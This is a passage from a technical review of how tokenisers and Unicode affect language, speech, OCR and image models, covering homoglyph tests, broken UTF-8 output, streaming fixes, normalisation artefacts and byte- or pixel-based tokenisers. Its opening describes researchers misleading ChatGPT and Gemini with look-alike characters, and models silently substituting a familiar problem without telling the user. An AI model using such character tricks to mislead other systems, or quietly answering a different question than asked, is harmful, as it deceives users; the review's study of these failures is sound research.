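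Simple substitution did not stop the models from answering well-known questions. ChatGPT and Gemini solved a textbook problem about rational and irrational numbers even after Alexander and colleagues had altered nearly every character in part of it, which made it hard for people to read. The models also solved it when the word "rational" was missing, and put the word back without saying so. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the problem.

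They therefore changed the problems before adding homoglyphs. One version was about the product of 7x and y, with a look-alike character in place of the 7. ChatGPT left out the number and proved the statement for x and y. In a puzzle that normally starts with an eight-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. Gemini still solved it for eight gallons.

The assistants sometimes noticed the odd character. In a question about a sum of fractions, the researchers replaced one numerator with a look-alike of 7. ChatGPT remarked that some symbols seemed to have displayed incorrectly, then solved the familiar version, in which every numerator is 1. When all four numerators had the same look-alike, it read them as π and used π throughout the calculation. The repetition gave it enough context to treat the symbol as a quantity, though it chose the wrong one.

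Alexander and colleagues report that they could mislead the assistants on every question, but this result does not measure how often the assistants fail in ordinary use. They first asked the assistants about individual look-alike characters and kept those that the assistants could not identify. They then tried up to five versions of a question on ChatGPT (1.54 on average) and up to twelve on Gemini (1.67 on average). The study does not name the model versions, and it gives the number of questions as 69 in the text but 164 in its chart captions. The number of altered characters ranges from 0 to 10, so at least one question apparently counted as a success without any look-alike characters.

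The study attributes the errors to the tokeniser but did not examine any tokens. The answers fit a simpler explanation, in which the assistant cannot identify a character and substitutes whatever usually appears in that position. A researcher could test the two explanations by giving an open model the same question with the look-alike split into different tokens, as Jang and colleagues did with their strings.

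If an image generator's language model fills gaps in the same way, it would cope better with prompts where the context shows what is missing. When a Greek alpha replaces the "a" before "city in bright sunshine", the model can restore it because English needs an article there. When a look-alike digit replaces the 7 in "7 cats on a sofa", the context doesn't indicate the number, so the generator would have to guess how many cats to draw, and the user would see no sign that it had guessed.

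## Broken characters in the text that models write

Models that caption images, transcribe speech or read text from photographs output tokens one at a time, and a tokeniser joins them into text. Many vocabularies contain tokens that hold only part of a character, so the output can contain bytes that don't form a valid character. The text can also be readable but wrong, which is harder to notice.

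### Why ill-formed text is always possible

A sequence of bytes is well-formed UTF-8 if it consists entirely of whole characters, and ill-formed otherwise. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can write ill-formed text if its vocabulary contains even one token that is ill-formed by itself. Their proof relies on the model being able to output any token at any step and stop after any step. For example, if E0 A4 is a token, the model can output those two bytes and stop, but they do not form a whole character.

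The theorem applies to byte fallback as well as to byte-level BPE, because a single-byte token such as 0x85 is ill-formed UTF-8 on its own. The theorem does not show how often a model will produce ill-formed output.

Another theorem concerns decoding, the conversion of bytes into characters. Software that handles text in pieces often relies on this equation, where x and y are two sequences of bytes:

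decode(x + y) = decode(x) + decode(y)

Encoding characters as bytes is a homomorphism, which means that encoding two strings separately and joining the results gives the same bytes as encoding the joined string. This works because a character has the same bytes wherever it appears. Decoding is not a homomorphism, because decoding two byte sequences separately forces a character boundary between them, and the joined sequence may not have a boundary there.

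When a decoder meets ill-formed bytes, it can stop with an error, drop them, or replace them with � (U+FFFD, the replacement character). Tokenisers generally replace them. The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping the bytes because the text on either side may join up and take on a new meaning. Firestone and colleagues note that this is a particular risk when a computer runs code that a model wrote.

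### Characters that break during streaming

Chat services usually display text while the model is still writing it. The vocabulary cl100k_base splits the Devanagari letter अ into two tokens, one containing the bytes E0 A4 and the other the byte 85. If the software decodes each token as it arrives rather than both together, the user sees two replacement characters instead of अ, even though the model's output is correct.

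In 2023 a user reported missing and garbled characters in Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running language models on a server. The same fault affected three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, and all of them adopted much the same fix. The software keeps the tokens it has received and decodes the most recent ones together. It releases new text only if the result has grown and does not end in �. This is what happens with the first six tokens of the opening word of the *Rigveda*:

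| Token | Decoded alone | Released with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 | � | nothing |
| 85 | � | अ |
| E0 A4 | � | nothing |
| 97 | � | ग |
| E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | vowel-cancelling sign, then � | nothing |
| A8 | � | vowel-cancelling sign, then न |

The program stores two positions in the list of tokens so that it doesn't have to decode the whole text again for every token. vLLM's documentation page *detokenizer utils* describes functions that still use such positions.

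The fix cannot help if the text ends partway through a character. If the model reaches a length limit after the fifth token, the user gets only अग. The vowel-cancelling sign is missing even though all its bytes have arrived, because the software is holding it back with the unfinished letter. The fix also doesn't correct the model's own errors. If a model writes E0 A4 and then a space, the text no longer ends in �, so the software releases it with the � inside.

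### Valid characters and correct characters

How often models make such errors depends on their training. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of web text, 10% of it English and 30% each Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its vocabulary has only 8,000 entries, so it represents many characters as bytes. They tested 420 versions of the model saved at different points in training.

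The tests gave the model the opening bytes of a character and had it continue. In one test it received only those bytes. In the other it also received the beginning of a sentence in which the character belonged. A caption for a picture of a cat shows the possible outcomes. The Chinese character 猫 ("cat") is E7 8C AB, and the model has already written E7 8C:

| Next byte | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
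| AB | 猫 ("cat") | correct |
| AC | 猬 ("hedgehog") | valid but wrong |
| 20 | � and a space | invalid |

To follow how the model learned UTF-8, Moon and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit for unfinished characters:

validity = (b + p × u) / n

Here b is the number of bytes in complete characters, u the number in an unfinished character at the end, p the share of that character already written, and n the total number of bytes. An output of 猫 followed by E7 8C has one complete three-byte character and two of the three bytes of another, so it scores (3 + ⅔ × 2) / 5, or about 0.87.

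They compared this with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens. When the model received only the opening bytes, perplexity levelled off after 2.1 billion training tokens and validity after 4.2 billion. A developer who stopped training when perplexity levelled off would therefore get a model whose ability to produce valid characters was still improving. But when the model had a sentence as context, validity levelled off first. Most real writing has context, so the delay matters mainly for text such as isolated names and symbols. The finding comes from a single training run.

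At the end of training, validity without context was 96.2% for common characters and 95.3% for rare ones. It was 87.0% for characters that never occurred in training, but those all take four bytes, and the model had seen hardly any four-byte characters. When Moon and colleagues gave the model only the byte F0, which begins most four-byte characters, it always completed the same emoji, two pink hearts. That emoji is a valid character, so the 0% validity they report for this case is hard to interpret.

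Writing the correct character was much harder than writing a valid one. Even with a sentence as context, the model completed the right character in only 60.3% of cases. Its other answers were often valid characters with a similar shape or meaning.

Moon and colleagues also ran the tests on ten open models:

| Model | Validity with partial credit | Output fully valid | Right character in context |
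|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, 0.4B | 93.5% | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.7% | 89.8% | 0.5% |

*Averages over languages and numbers of opening bytes, after five generated tokens*

Some of the outputs not counted as fully valid were probably just unfinished, because the test stopped after five tokens. The last column should also be read with care, because the test forced Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 to continue from a point they would seldom reach in ordinary use. Their large vocabularies have single tokens for many more Chinese and Korean characters, so they rarely have to spell a common character byte by byte. Qwen3.5's score of 0.5% therefore does not mean that it gets 99.5% of Chinese characters wrong. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with small vocabularies did better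 because they had more practice with bytes, which is plausible.

### What constrained decoding repairs

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing text that breaks a set of rules. Before each step, a program works out which tokens the rules allow and sets the probability of all others to zero. A small state machine can apply the rules of UTF-8, because it only has to track whether the text is at a character boundary and, if not, which bytes can come next.

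After E7 8C, the program allows only tokens that begin with a byte from 80 to BF. This rules out the space, so the output cannot become invalid at this point. The program still allows AC, which would produce 猬 instead of 猫, because both characters are valid and the rules of UTF-8 don't depend on what is in the picture.

Moon and colleagues found direct evidence of this limit in 51 of their model's errors. In each, the model gave the correct ending a higher overall probability than the one it wrote, but missed it by always picking the most likely next token. UTF-8 allowed every wrong byte, so restricting the output to valid UTF-8 would not have prevented these errors. Almost regardless of context, the model wrote the same byte after a given opening byte, such as 80 after E3. A search that keeps several candidate endings might recover the correct one, but they did not test this.

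A constraint on a model's output can also cause errors if it checks characters instead of bytes. The mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all"), for example, can be split into two tokens, one containing the bytes E2 88 and the other the byte 80. A program that expects whole characters cannot interpret the first token, so it may reject it or crash. Firestone and colleagues found this fault in two tools, Synchromesh and SynCode, and rebuilt SynCode to check bytes. They then had a model choose one of three emoji for each of 100 tweets. The old version of SynCode crashed every time, while the new one always produced a valid emoji, with an accuracy of 62%.

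### Speech recognition with bytes

A speech recogniser that outputs whole characters needs a separate output for each one. *Bytes are All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared such recognisers with versions that output bytes. The Japanese recogniser needed about 4,800 characters and the Korean one 2,700, and the transcripts of the test recordings still contained characters missing from these lists. The byte version needed 256 outputs for any language.

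Byte and character outputs had the same error rates for English and Spanish. Bytes reduced the Japanese error rate from 13.8% to 13.2% and the Korean one from 26.5% to 25.8%. The Japanese gain came mainly from English words. The character version wrote "oogle" for "google" and "i-i" for "wi-fi", presumably because its Japanese training text contained too few Latin letters. On 476 Japanese sentences that contained English, bytes reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 22.4%.

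*Bilingual End-to-End ASR with Byte-Level Subwords* (2022) notes that byte output can be up to four times as long as character output and can be ill-formed. BPE shortens the output but does not guarantee valid text, as *Optimizing Byte-level Representation for End-to-end ASR* (2024) points out. Both papers describe a program that repairs the output by finding the reading of the bytes that recovers the most whole characters. Given E7 8C E7 8C AB, it would discard the first two bytes and return 猫, but it could not restore the character that the discarded bytes should have begun.

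*BBPE16* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) changes the encoding instead. UTF-16 is an alternative to UTF-8 that stores most characters in modern use as two bytes. The Korean syllable 한 takes three bytes in UTF-8 (ED 95 9C) but two in the form of UTF-16 the paper uses (5C D5). The tokeniser converts text to UTF-16, applies ordinary BPE to the bytes, and converts the result back to UTF-8.

| Test | UTF-8 | UTF-16 |
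|---|---|---|
| English, clean recordings: errors | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Korean, clean recordings: errors | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Chinese: errors | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Chinese: tokens per recording | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| Additional Chinese dataset: tokens per recording | 28.9 | 25.9 |

*Recognisers trained on all three languages. Errors are wrong words in English and Korean, and wrong characters in Chinese.*

Accuracy hardly changed. The benefit is speed, because the original Chinese recordings needed 4.6% fewer tokens and an additional dataset needed 10.4% fewer. Korean needed only about 1% fewer, since merges had already removed most of its disadvantage.

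Kim and colleagues also emphasise that Korean and Chinese share 573 tokens with UTF-16, up from 95 with UTF-8, and that English shares some with both, up from none. These shared tokens are mostly a coincidence of the encoding. In UTF-16, the byte 41 can be half of a Latin A or half of a Chinese character, while in UTF-8 the bytes of English letters never occur in Chinese characters. Error rates barely changed, so there is no sign that sharing these tokens helps a recogniser.

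UTF-16 also makes some errors harder to detect. In UTF-8, the first bits of each byte show whether it begins a character, so a decoder can detect a missing byte and find the next boundary. UTF-16 bytes have no such marks. The Korean word 한국 ("Korea") is 5C D5 6D AD in UTF-16. If a recogniser leaves out the first byte, the next two form U+6DD5, a valid Chinese character, and the decoder pairs the later bytes wrongly too until something restores the correct pairing. Kim and colleagues do not report how often their recogniser writes broken or shifted text.

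### Transcripts in the wrong script

A speech recogniser can also write well-formed text in a script that its users cannot read. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (Rahman, 2026) tested ten recognisers, including seven sizes of OpenAI's Whisper, on ten languages and measured the share of each transcript's letters that belonged to the language's usual script. The share was below 10% in 21 of the 100 pairs of recogniser and language. Twenty of those pairs involved Whisper, although Rahman had set it to the correct language.

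One version of Whisper, large-v2, transcribed Bengali speech in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Its word error rate was 113%, but that metric doesn't distinguish the wrong script from other errors. Two recognisers from Meta, MMS and SeamlessM4T, never wrote in the wrong script. Rahman chose six of the languages because he expected problems with them, so the 21% figure is not an estimate for languages in general.

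The other model that failed was Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that accepts audio. Given Urdu speech and a prompt that only asked for a transcription, it wrote mostly in Devanagari, and only 6.5% of its letters were in the Arabic script. When the prompt named the language and the script, the share rose to 97.0%. Spoken Urdu is very similar to Hindi, which is written in Devanagari, so the model probably recognised much of the speech but wrote it in the wrong script.

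Whether this should count as a recognition error depends on the purpose. A transcript in the wrong script doesn't help a user who can't read that script. But writing a correctly heard word in Latin letters is a different mistake from mishearing it, so *SN-WER* (2026) proposes an additional score that ignores differences of script. Ignoring script lowers Whisper's word error rate on Odia from 113% to 102%, so most of the errors there have other causes.

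### Scoring that removes vowels

Before computing an error rate, researchers normally remove differences that don't matter, such as capitals and punctuation. Whisper's developers published code for this, which other groups adopted. For languages other than English, the code applies NFKC normalisation and then replaces every character Unicode classifies as a mark with a space. The Finnish ä survives because NFKC makes it a single letter. The vowel signs of Indian scripts are marks, so the code deletes them and splits words where they stood.

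The Hindi word उदाहरण ("example") becomes उद हरण, which makes errors disappear from the score:

| Recogniser's output | Error rate on the original word | Error rate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| उदीहरण (one wrong vowel) | 1 of 1 word, 100% | 0 of 2 words, 0% |
| उदाहरन (one wrong consonant) | 1 of 1 word, 100% | 1 of 2 words, 50% |

Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured the effect with Whisper's small model and with versions of it that developers had trained further for each language:

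| Language | Original model | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

*Percentage points by which normalisation lowers the word error rate*

The fall of three to five points in English and Finnish is a rough estimate of the legitimate effect of removing punctuation and capitals. Most of the much larger fall in the Indian languages is probably an artefact. Manohar and colleagues did not score the same transcripts with punctuation removed and vowels intact, which would have measured the distortion exactly. Tamil and Malayalam are affected more than Hindi because their words are longer and break into more pieces.

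Whisper's normalisation code is still widely used. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), both the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, and NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations rely on it. The code distorts results only for languages that write vowels or other essential signs as marks, but it makes published error rates for those languages hard to compare between groups.

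Better normalisation rules require knowledge of each language. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a set of rules for Hindi, Telugu and Odia that applies NFC, removes punctuation, writes out numbers as words and keeps the vowels. It also ignores the dot that distinguishes some pairs of letters, because writers often leave it out. No native speaker has yet reviewed its Telugu and Odia number words, so its error rates in those languages are not comparable with figures from elsewhere.

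### Reading text in images

In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models read text in 158 scripts. They rendered real sentences, or single words where they had no sentences, as images in standard fonts and had the models transcribe them. A transcript counted as correct if its errors amounted to no more than 5% of the characters.

| Model | Latin | Nine other common scripts | 148 rarer scripts |
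|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |

*Share of correct transcripts, with every script in a group weighted equally*

The rarer scripts include ancient ones such as Linear B, but also Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. Some test images were unfair to the models, such as those showing Mongolian written horizontally instead of vertically. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 were not their developers' strongest models, so the best current systems may read more scripts than they did.

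When the models failed, they seldom left the answer blank. On average over all scripts, 68.4% of the outputs were in the wrong script, 13.1% were meaningless strings such as repeated digits, and 6.0% were empty. Models turned Gujarati into Devanagari, and Thaana (the script of the Maldives) into Arabic. The exception was dots.ocr, which returned nothing in 42.1% of cases. An empty output is more useful than a false transcript to someone who cannot read the script, because they would not notice the error.

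A model can produce a wrong transcript because it does not recognise the shapes, or because it recognises them but outputs the wrong characters. Two comparisons in the study help to separate these causes.

Kargaran and colleagues made a second version of each image that looked like an old document, with worn ink and a textured background. The text to transcribe was the same, so any loss of accuracy must begin in the models' visual processing. For Latin text, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its correct transcripts and olmOCR-2, an open model, lost 19.7%.

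They also gave GPT-4.1 a hint consisting of the language, the script and a sorted list of all the characters in the image. The hint narrowed down what the model had to write without changing the image. The share of correct transcripts rose by more than 20 percentage points for Chinese, and Cyrillic and Thai also improved noticeably. Without the hint, the model tended to replace rare Chinese characters with common ones that look similar, so many of its Chinese errors were valid characters but the wrong ones.

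The hint made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts in this test. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the model had seen too little of these scripts, both as images and as text. The result does not show which shortage limits the model, because a model that cannot assemble a letter from its bytes may fail even with the letter in the prompt. A researcher could find out by asking the model to copy the same sentence from typed text. If it copied typed Khmer correctly but failed on the image, the problem would be in its vision. If it failed at both, better images would not be enough, because the model could not write Khmer reliably.

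## Tokenisers built on scripts, bytes or pixels

A model that cannot copy a typed Khmer sentence may need more Khmer text, a better encoding of Khmer letters, or both. Several groups have worked on the encoding. Some redesign the tokeniser's vocabulary, some drop the vocabulary and give the model bytes, and others give it pictures of the letters.

### Encoding a character by its script

Land and Arnett's SCRIPT-BPE merges frequent pairs as ordinary BPE does, but it starts with two tokens per character instead of one to four bytes. A block token stands for the character's script and type, such as Odia letters and marks, and an index token gives the character's place within that block. A block holds at most 1,448 characters, the number of Latin letters and marks, so Chinese characters fill dozens of blocks. The starting vocabulary has 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens.

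SCRIPT-BPE's merging rule is also stricter. A block token can join an index token to complete a character, and whole characters can join each other, but no merge can combine the end of one character with the start of the next. Land and Arnett tested this rule on vocabularies of 64,000 entries for twelve languages. It reduced the average number of tokens that mix whole and partial characters from 6,048 to zero in SCRIPT-BPE's vocabularies, and a similar rule for byte-level BPE reduced it from 5,193 to 183. Without the rule, the byte-level vocabulary for Thai had the most mixed tokens, at 42,831. The rule did not make tokenised texts longer, so a developer who wants to keep UTF-8 can get most of the benefit from the rule alone.

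Before merging, SCRIPT-BPE groups neighbouring characters of the same script and type. Vowel signs count as the same type as letters, so हिन्दी stays in one piece, whereas CLIP's splitting rule cuts it into six. In Land and Arnett's multilingual test, Hindi needed 0.51 tokens per character with GPT-4's splitting rule, which cuts at vowel signs, and 0.32 with SCRIPT-BPE's. But GPT-4o's splitting rule also reached 0.32 with ordinary bytes. With that rule, the average over the twelve languages was 0.3765 tokens per character for bytes and 0.3764 for SCRIPT-BPE. The choice of starting units therefore hardly matters once merges cover a script well, though it does matter for characters too rare to merge.

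SCRIPT-BPE does not help with homoglyphs. It splits "cat" with a Cyrillic а into three groups, because the middle letter belongs to another script. The encoding of a Greek letter without its own token would always begin with the same Greek block token, which could help a text encoder associate Greek letters with Greece. Land and Arnett did not train a language model with their tokeniser, so this effect is a guess.

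### Adding tokens for Indian scripts

Shravan's BrahmicTokenizer-131K keeps byte-level BPE but changes the vocabulary. Shravan took OpenAI's o200k_base, which has 200,019 entries, and cut it to 131,072 by removing tokens for scripts outside the project's scope. Shravan then counted how often the remaining entries occurred in about a billion tokens of mostly Indian text, and found 2,372 that occurred rarely or never. Shravan replaced these with new tokens, mainly letters and word pieces in nine Indian scripts. Odia received the most, with 663.

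The Odia word ଭାଷା ("language") has two letters and two vowel signs, making four code points of three bytes each.

| Tokeniser | Tokens for ଭାଷା | Copies that fit into 75 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo's byte-level BPE, no Odia tokens | 12 | 6 |
| SCRIPT-BPE without Odia merges | 8 | 9 |
| SCRIPT-BPE with a merge for each character | 4 | 18 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | at most 4 | at least 18 |

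*The counts follow from the rules of each method. For the last row, Shravan reports that the tokeniser splits no character in a sentence containing this word.*

Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary is easy to beat in Odia, so a fairer comparison is with the OpenAI vocabulary that Shravan started from. Shravan improves on that vocabulary almost entirely in Odia. On FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences, the average Odia word takes 6.79 tokens with OpenAI's vocabulary and 4.13 with Shravan's. The average Hindi word takes 1.64 tokens with both, and the Tamil average falls only from 3.15 to 3.12. Most of Shravan's advantage over Mistral-Nemo in the other Indian languages therefore comes from OpenAI's original vocabulary.

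The improvement has a downside for other scripts. Shravan removed tokens for Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Chinese, Korean and several other scripts, so text in these scripts will often fall back to bytes. That includes Urdu, which millions of Indians write in the Arabic script. The listed removals add up to 38,345 tokens, but the vocabulary shrank by 68,947, so the full effect is unclear. Of the 2,156 new merges, 569 never occurred in the corpus that Shravan used to choose them, and some of the resulting tokens could be under-trained. Shravan did not train a model with the new vocabulary.

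### Shortening the bytes themselves

Characters without their own token could also be encoded in fewer units. In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025) note that the first bytes of common Chinese characters, E4 to E7, begin with the same six bits, 111001. Their method splits each character's 24 bits into groups of six, nine and nine instead of three bytes, and writes the six-bit group only at the start and when it changes. 猫和狗 ("cat and dog") then takes seven tokens instead of nine, one for the shared bits and two for each character. A version for Odia, which they did not test, would shorten ଭାଷା from twelve tokens to nine.

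Over whole translation datasets the savings were only 0.8% to 3.1%. Loose bytes made up 23% to 52% of the tokens, and even these shrank by only 3.6% to 6.4%. This is probably partly because the method has to write the six shared bits again whenever they change or an ordinary token comes in between. In a test with small translation models, the number of undecodable outputs among 5,000 fell from 1,522 to 121 for Korean and from 136 to 0 for Japanese. But these models were weak. For Chinese, 3,156 of the 5,000 outputs were empty with ordinary bytes and 2,545 with the new method. The experiment shows that a different encoding can make valid text easier to write, but not that it improves a competent model.

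### Models that read bytes directly

A model can also read bytes without merging them. ByT5, a version of T5, does this but otherwise keeps most of the design of a subword model, which reads words and word pieces. It can represent any character, but its inputs are at least four times as long on average as a subword model's, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A text encoder like CLIP's that read plain bytes could fit only 75 English letters into its 75 positions, and still only 25 Amharic ones.

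Newer models group the bytes internally. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first train a small model to predict the next byte, and use its uncertainty to decide where a group, or patch, should begin. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the predicted probability of byte v and the sum covers all 256 bytes. If four bytes are equally likely, H is 2. If one has a probability of 99% and another 1%, H is about 0.08. After "sunsh" the next letter is nearly certain, so the patch continues. After a space many letters are possible, so H is high and a new patch begins.

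The main model then works in three steps:

1. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one embedding. It uses an embedding for each byte and others for the runs of three to eight bytes that end there.
2. A large transformer processes the patches, which takes most of the computing time.
3. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained a model of this kind with eight billion parameters, and trained a comparison model on the same data using Llama 3's tokeniser. They also tested Llama 3.1, which was trained on sixteen times as much data.

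| Test | Llama 3 tokeniser | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the end of a story, clean text | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| The same with altered text | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Spelling and editing words | 27.5 | 54.1 | 20.0 |

*Percentage correct*

The alterations were missing or repeated letters, random capitals, all capitals, and capitals separated by spaces. Reading bytes helped considerably when the models had equal training data. With more training, Llama 3.1 caught up on altered text but not on spelling, so a subword model can learn to cope with many common alterations if it has enough data.

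Bytes also helped with rare scripts, but the translations were still too poor to be of much use. On BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference from 0 to 100, Armenian to English rose from 1.7 to 6.3 and Amharic to English from 1.3 to 3.1. From English into Thai and Vietnamese, the byte model did worse than the comparison model. Evidently, removing the gaps in a vocabulary does not make up for a shortage of training text.

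Grouping bytes into patches solves much of the length problem. Patches averaged about 4.5 bytes, similar to Llama 3's tokens. With patches of eight bytes, the model needed nearly 50% less computation to produce text. Rare scripts may benefit less. If the small model was trained on little Amharic, its predictions for many bytes will be uncertain and it will start new patches more often, so Amharic could still take more steps than English.

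### Converting an existing model to bytes

Few developers have adopted byte models. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used subword tokens, and suggested that training a competitive byte model from scratch is too expensive. They instead converted an existing open language model, Olmo 3. They kept its main part and trained small byte components to imitate its old token embeddings. Then they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training run.

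| Test | Olmo 3 (subwords) | Bolmo (converted) | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, English | 56.9 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Characters, other languages | 55.1 | 71.6 | 46.3 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |

*Scores of the versions with about seven billion parameters*

In the first two rows, the Byte Latent Transformer did worse than Olmo 3, the subword model, on tests about characters, which complicates the case for bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because Olmo 3 had much more training data. Bolmo's training also included exercises in manipulating letters. Bolmo still did better when they gave Olmo 3 the same extra training, so bytes helped, but the letter exercises probably did too.

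Bolmo also still partly relies on its old vocabulary. At each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest old token that ends there. At the t of "cat", that can be the token for the whole word. If the а is Cyrillic, it can only be a shorter piece such as "t". Bolmo still receives the c and the t as separate bytes, so it gets more information than a subword model, but one foreign letter still removes the embedding for the whole word.

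*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) reported that byte models can outperform subword models as size increases, even without a special architecture for grouping bytes. Its models used a different training method and embeddings for runs of bytes. They learned to collect information at certain positions, much as if they were dividing the text into words. Byte models now look more practical than they did a year earlier, but the result is new and comes from text-only models.

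Byte models still receive different inputs for homoglyphs. As Minixhofer and colleagues note, a byte model still has a tokeniser, UTF-8, with a vocabulary of 256 bytes. UTF-8 encodes Latin A as 41 and Greek capital alpha as CE 91. A byte model should recover a word with one foreign letter more often than a subword model, because the remaining letters keep their usual bytes. The Greek city could still appear, however, since a byte encoder trained on web captions could learn that CE often accompanies pictures of Greece. The alterations that Pagnoni and colleagues tested did not include look-alike letters, so both predictions are untested.

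### Why spelling helps with lettering

Lettering is the one image-generation task where character-level input has a clear advantage. To paint the word "bakery" on a shop sign, a generator needs the word's letters in order. If "bakery" is a single token, its ID doesn't encode those letters, and the model has to learn the spelling from other text. This can be difficult. In Pagnoni and colleagues' spelling test, the model with Llama 3's tokeniser spelled 1.1% of the words correctly, and the byte model 99.9%.

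Liu and colleagues tested the idea on image generators in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022). They trained some generators with text encoders that receive individual characters and others with encoders that receive word pieces. The character-based generators drew lettering more accurately, with the largest gains on rare words.

Lettering examples from Qwen-Image, which relies on a large subword model, suggest that by 2026 a byte encoder was no longer the only option for lettering. Large models learn the spelling of many tokens, but Minixhofer and colleagues point out that they still fall short on tasks that require it. A byte encoder should therefore help most with unusual names and rare words, which the Qwen-Image examples do not test systematically.

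### Models that read pictures of text

A model that receives text rendered as an image does not need to learn that Latin A and Greek alpha look alike. PIXEL, a language model that Rust and colleagues introduced in 2022, processes rendered text in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Researchers had already tried rendered text in machine translation, and Pixel-TTS later used PIXEL's patches for speech.

*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025) combines an ordinary vocabulary with pictures of its tokens. The method draws every token in a fixed font, resizes the drawing to 32 by 32 pixels, and converts the pixels into an embedding. Training never changes these embeddings, so all learning about meaning has to happen in the later layers.

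Models with up to 500 million parameters learned to predict text about as well with fixed embeddings as with ordinary trainable ones. Even random patterns of pixels worked, though learning took five to ten times as long. Later layers can therefore build meaning from embeddings that contain none, and information about shape speeds this up.

Bochkov also claims that fixed embeddings improve reasoning. On MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question, a model with fixed embeddings scored 22.3% and the same model with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so neither score is evidence of reasoning. A score as low as 11.4% more likely reflects a problem with the answer format.

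Bochkov did not test homoglyphs. If the font draws Latin A and Greek alpha identically, their embeddings are also identical, and the model cannot turn the alpha into a Greek city. Inside a word, however, a homoglyph can change how the text is split into tokens. "Cat" may be one token with one picture of three letters. With a Cyrillic а it becomes several tokens, each with its own picture stretched to the full square, so the pictures no longer resemble the original. PIXEL and Pixel-TTS avoid this because they do not combine letters into tokens of varying length.

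Sequence length also depends on the vocabulary. One of Bochkov's tokenisers, which works mostly with single characters, averages 1.49 characters per token in Armenian, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4's. In English it averages 1.74, compared with 4.15. Token lengths are more even across languages, but English text takes more than twice as many tokens as it does with GPT-4's tokeniser.

### What rendering loses

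Rendering makes the font part of the input. A font without Ethiopic letters typically draws the same empty box for each one, so the model can't tell them apart, just as if they had all become the same unknown token. Changing fonts after training could change every embedding. Arigala and colleagues describe vTTS, a 2022 speech synthesiser that reads rendered text, in which bold, italic or underlined letters could change the emphasis and emotion of the speech. This is useful if the writer chose the style, but unwanted if it came from a web page.

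Pixel-TTS draws each character separately, which suits the Latin script but works less well for Arabic. Most Arabic letters change shape to join their neighbours, and the zero-width non-joiner, a character that prevents joining, is blank when drawn alone. Rendering whole words would preserve the joined shapes, but the image would no longer divide neatly into letters.

The amount of computation depends on the design. Pixel-TTS stores an image of each character in advance, so rendering adds little work. The number of positions matters more than rendering. At one character per position, CLIP's limit would allow 75 characters in any script, which is three times as many as Amharic gets in the worst case but far fewer than English gets now.

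Some letters should also be read differently even though they look the same. In capitals, the Russian word РОТ ("mouth") is identical to the English POT. A tokeniser gives the two words different numbers, so a model can tell them apart even as one-word prompts. An image generator that reads only shapes cannot tell whether to draw a mouth or a pot, and a speech synthesiser that reads only shapes cannot tell whether the word starts with an r or a p. The surrounding words usually settle the question in longer texts, but image prompts and labels are often too short for that.

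### How the approaches compare

No method here deals with all three failures. The table also includes normalisation and the two retraining methods from earlier, because a developer could combine them with a new tokeniser. (E) marks results from experiments or measurements, and (R) marks reasoning from how a method works.

| Approach | Lost meaning | Shifted meaning | Excessive length |
|---|---|---|---|
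| NFKC normalisation | restores most styled text (E) | leaves Greek alpha unchanged (R) | small savings in Indian scripts, partly from other rules (E) |
| Homoglyph unlearning | may restore words containing the trained letters (R) | removes most of the effect for five trained characters (E) | no change (R) |
| LEAF | recovers part of the meaning after typing errors (E) | probably no change for Greek alpha (R) | no change (R) |
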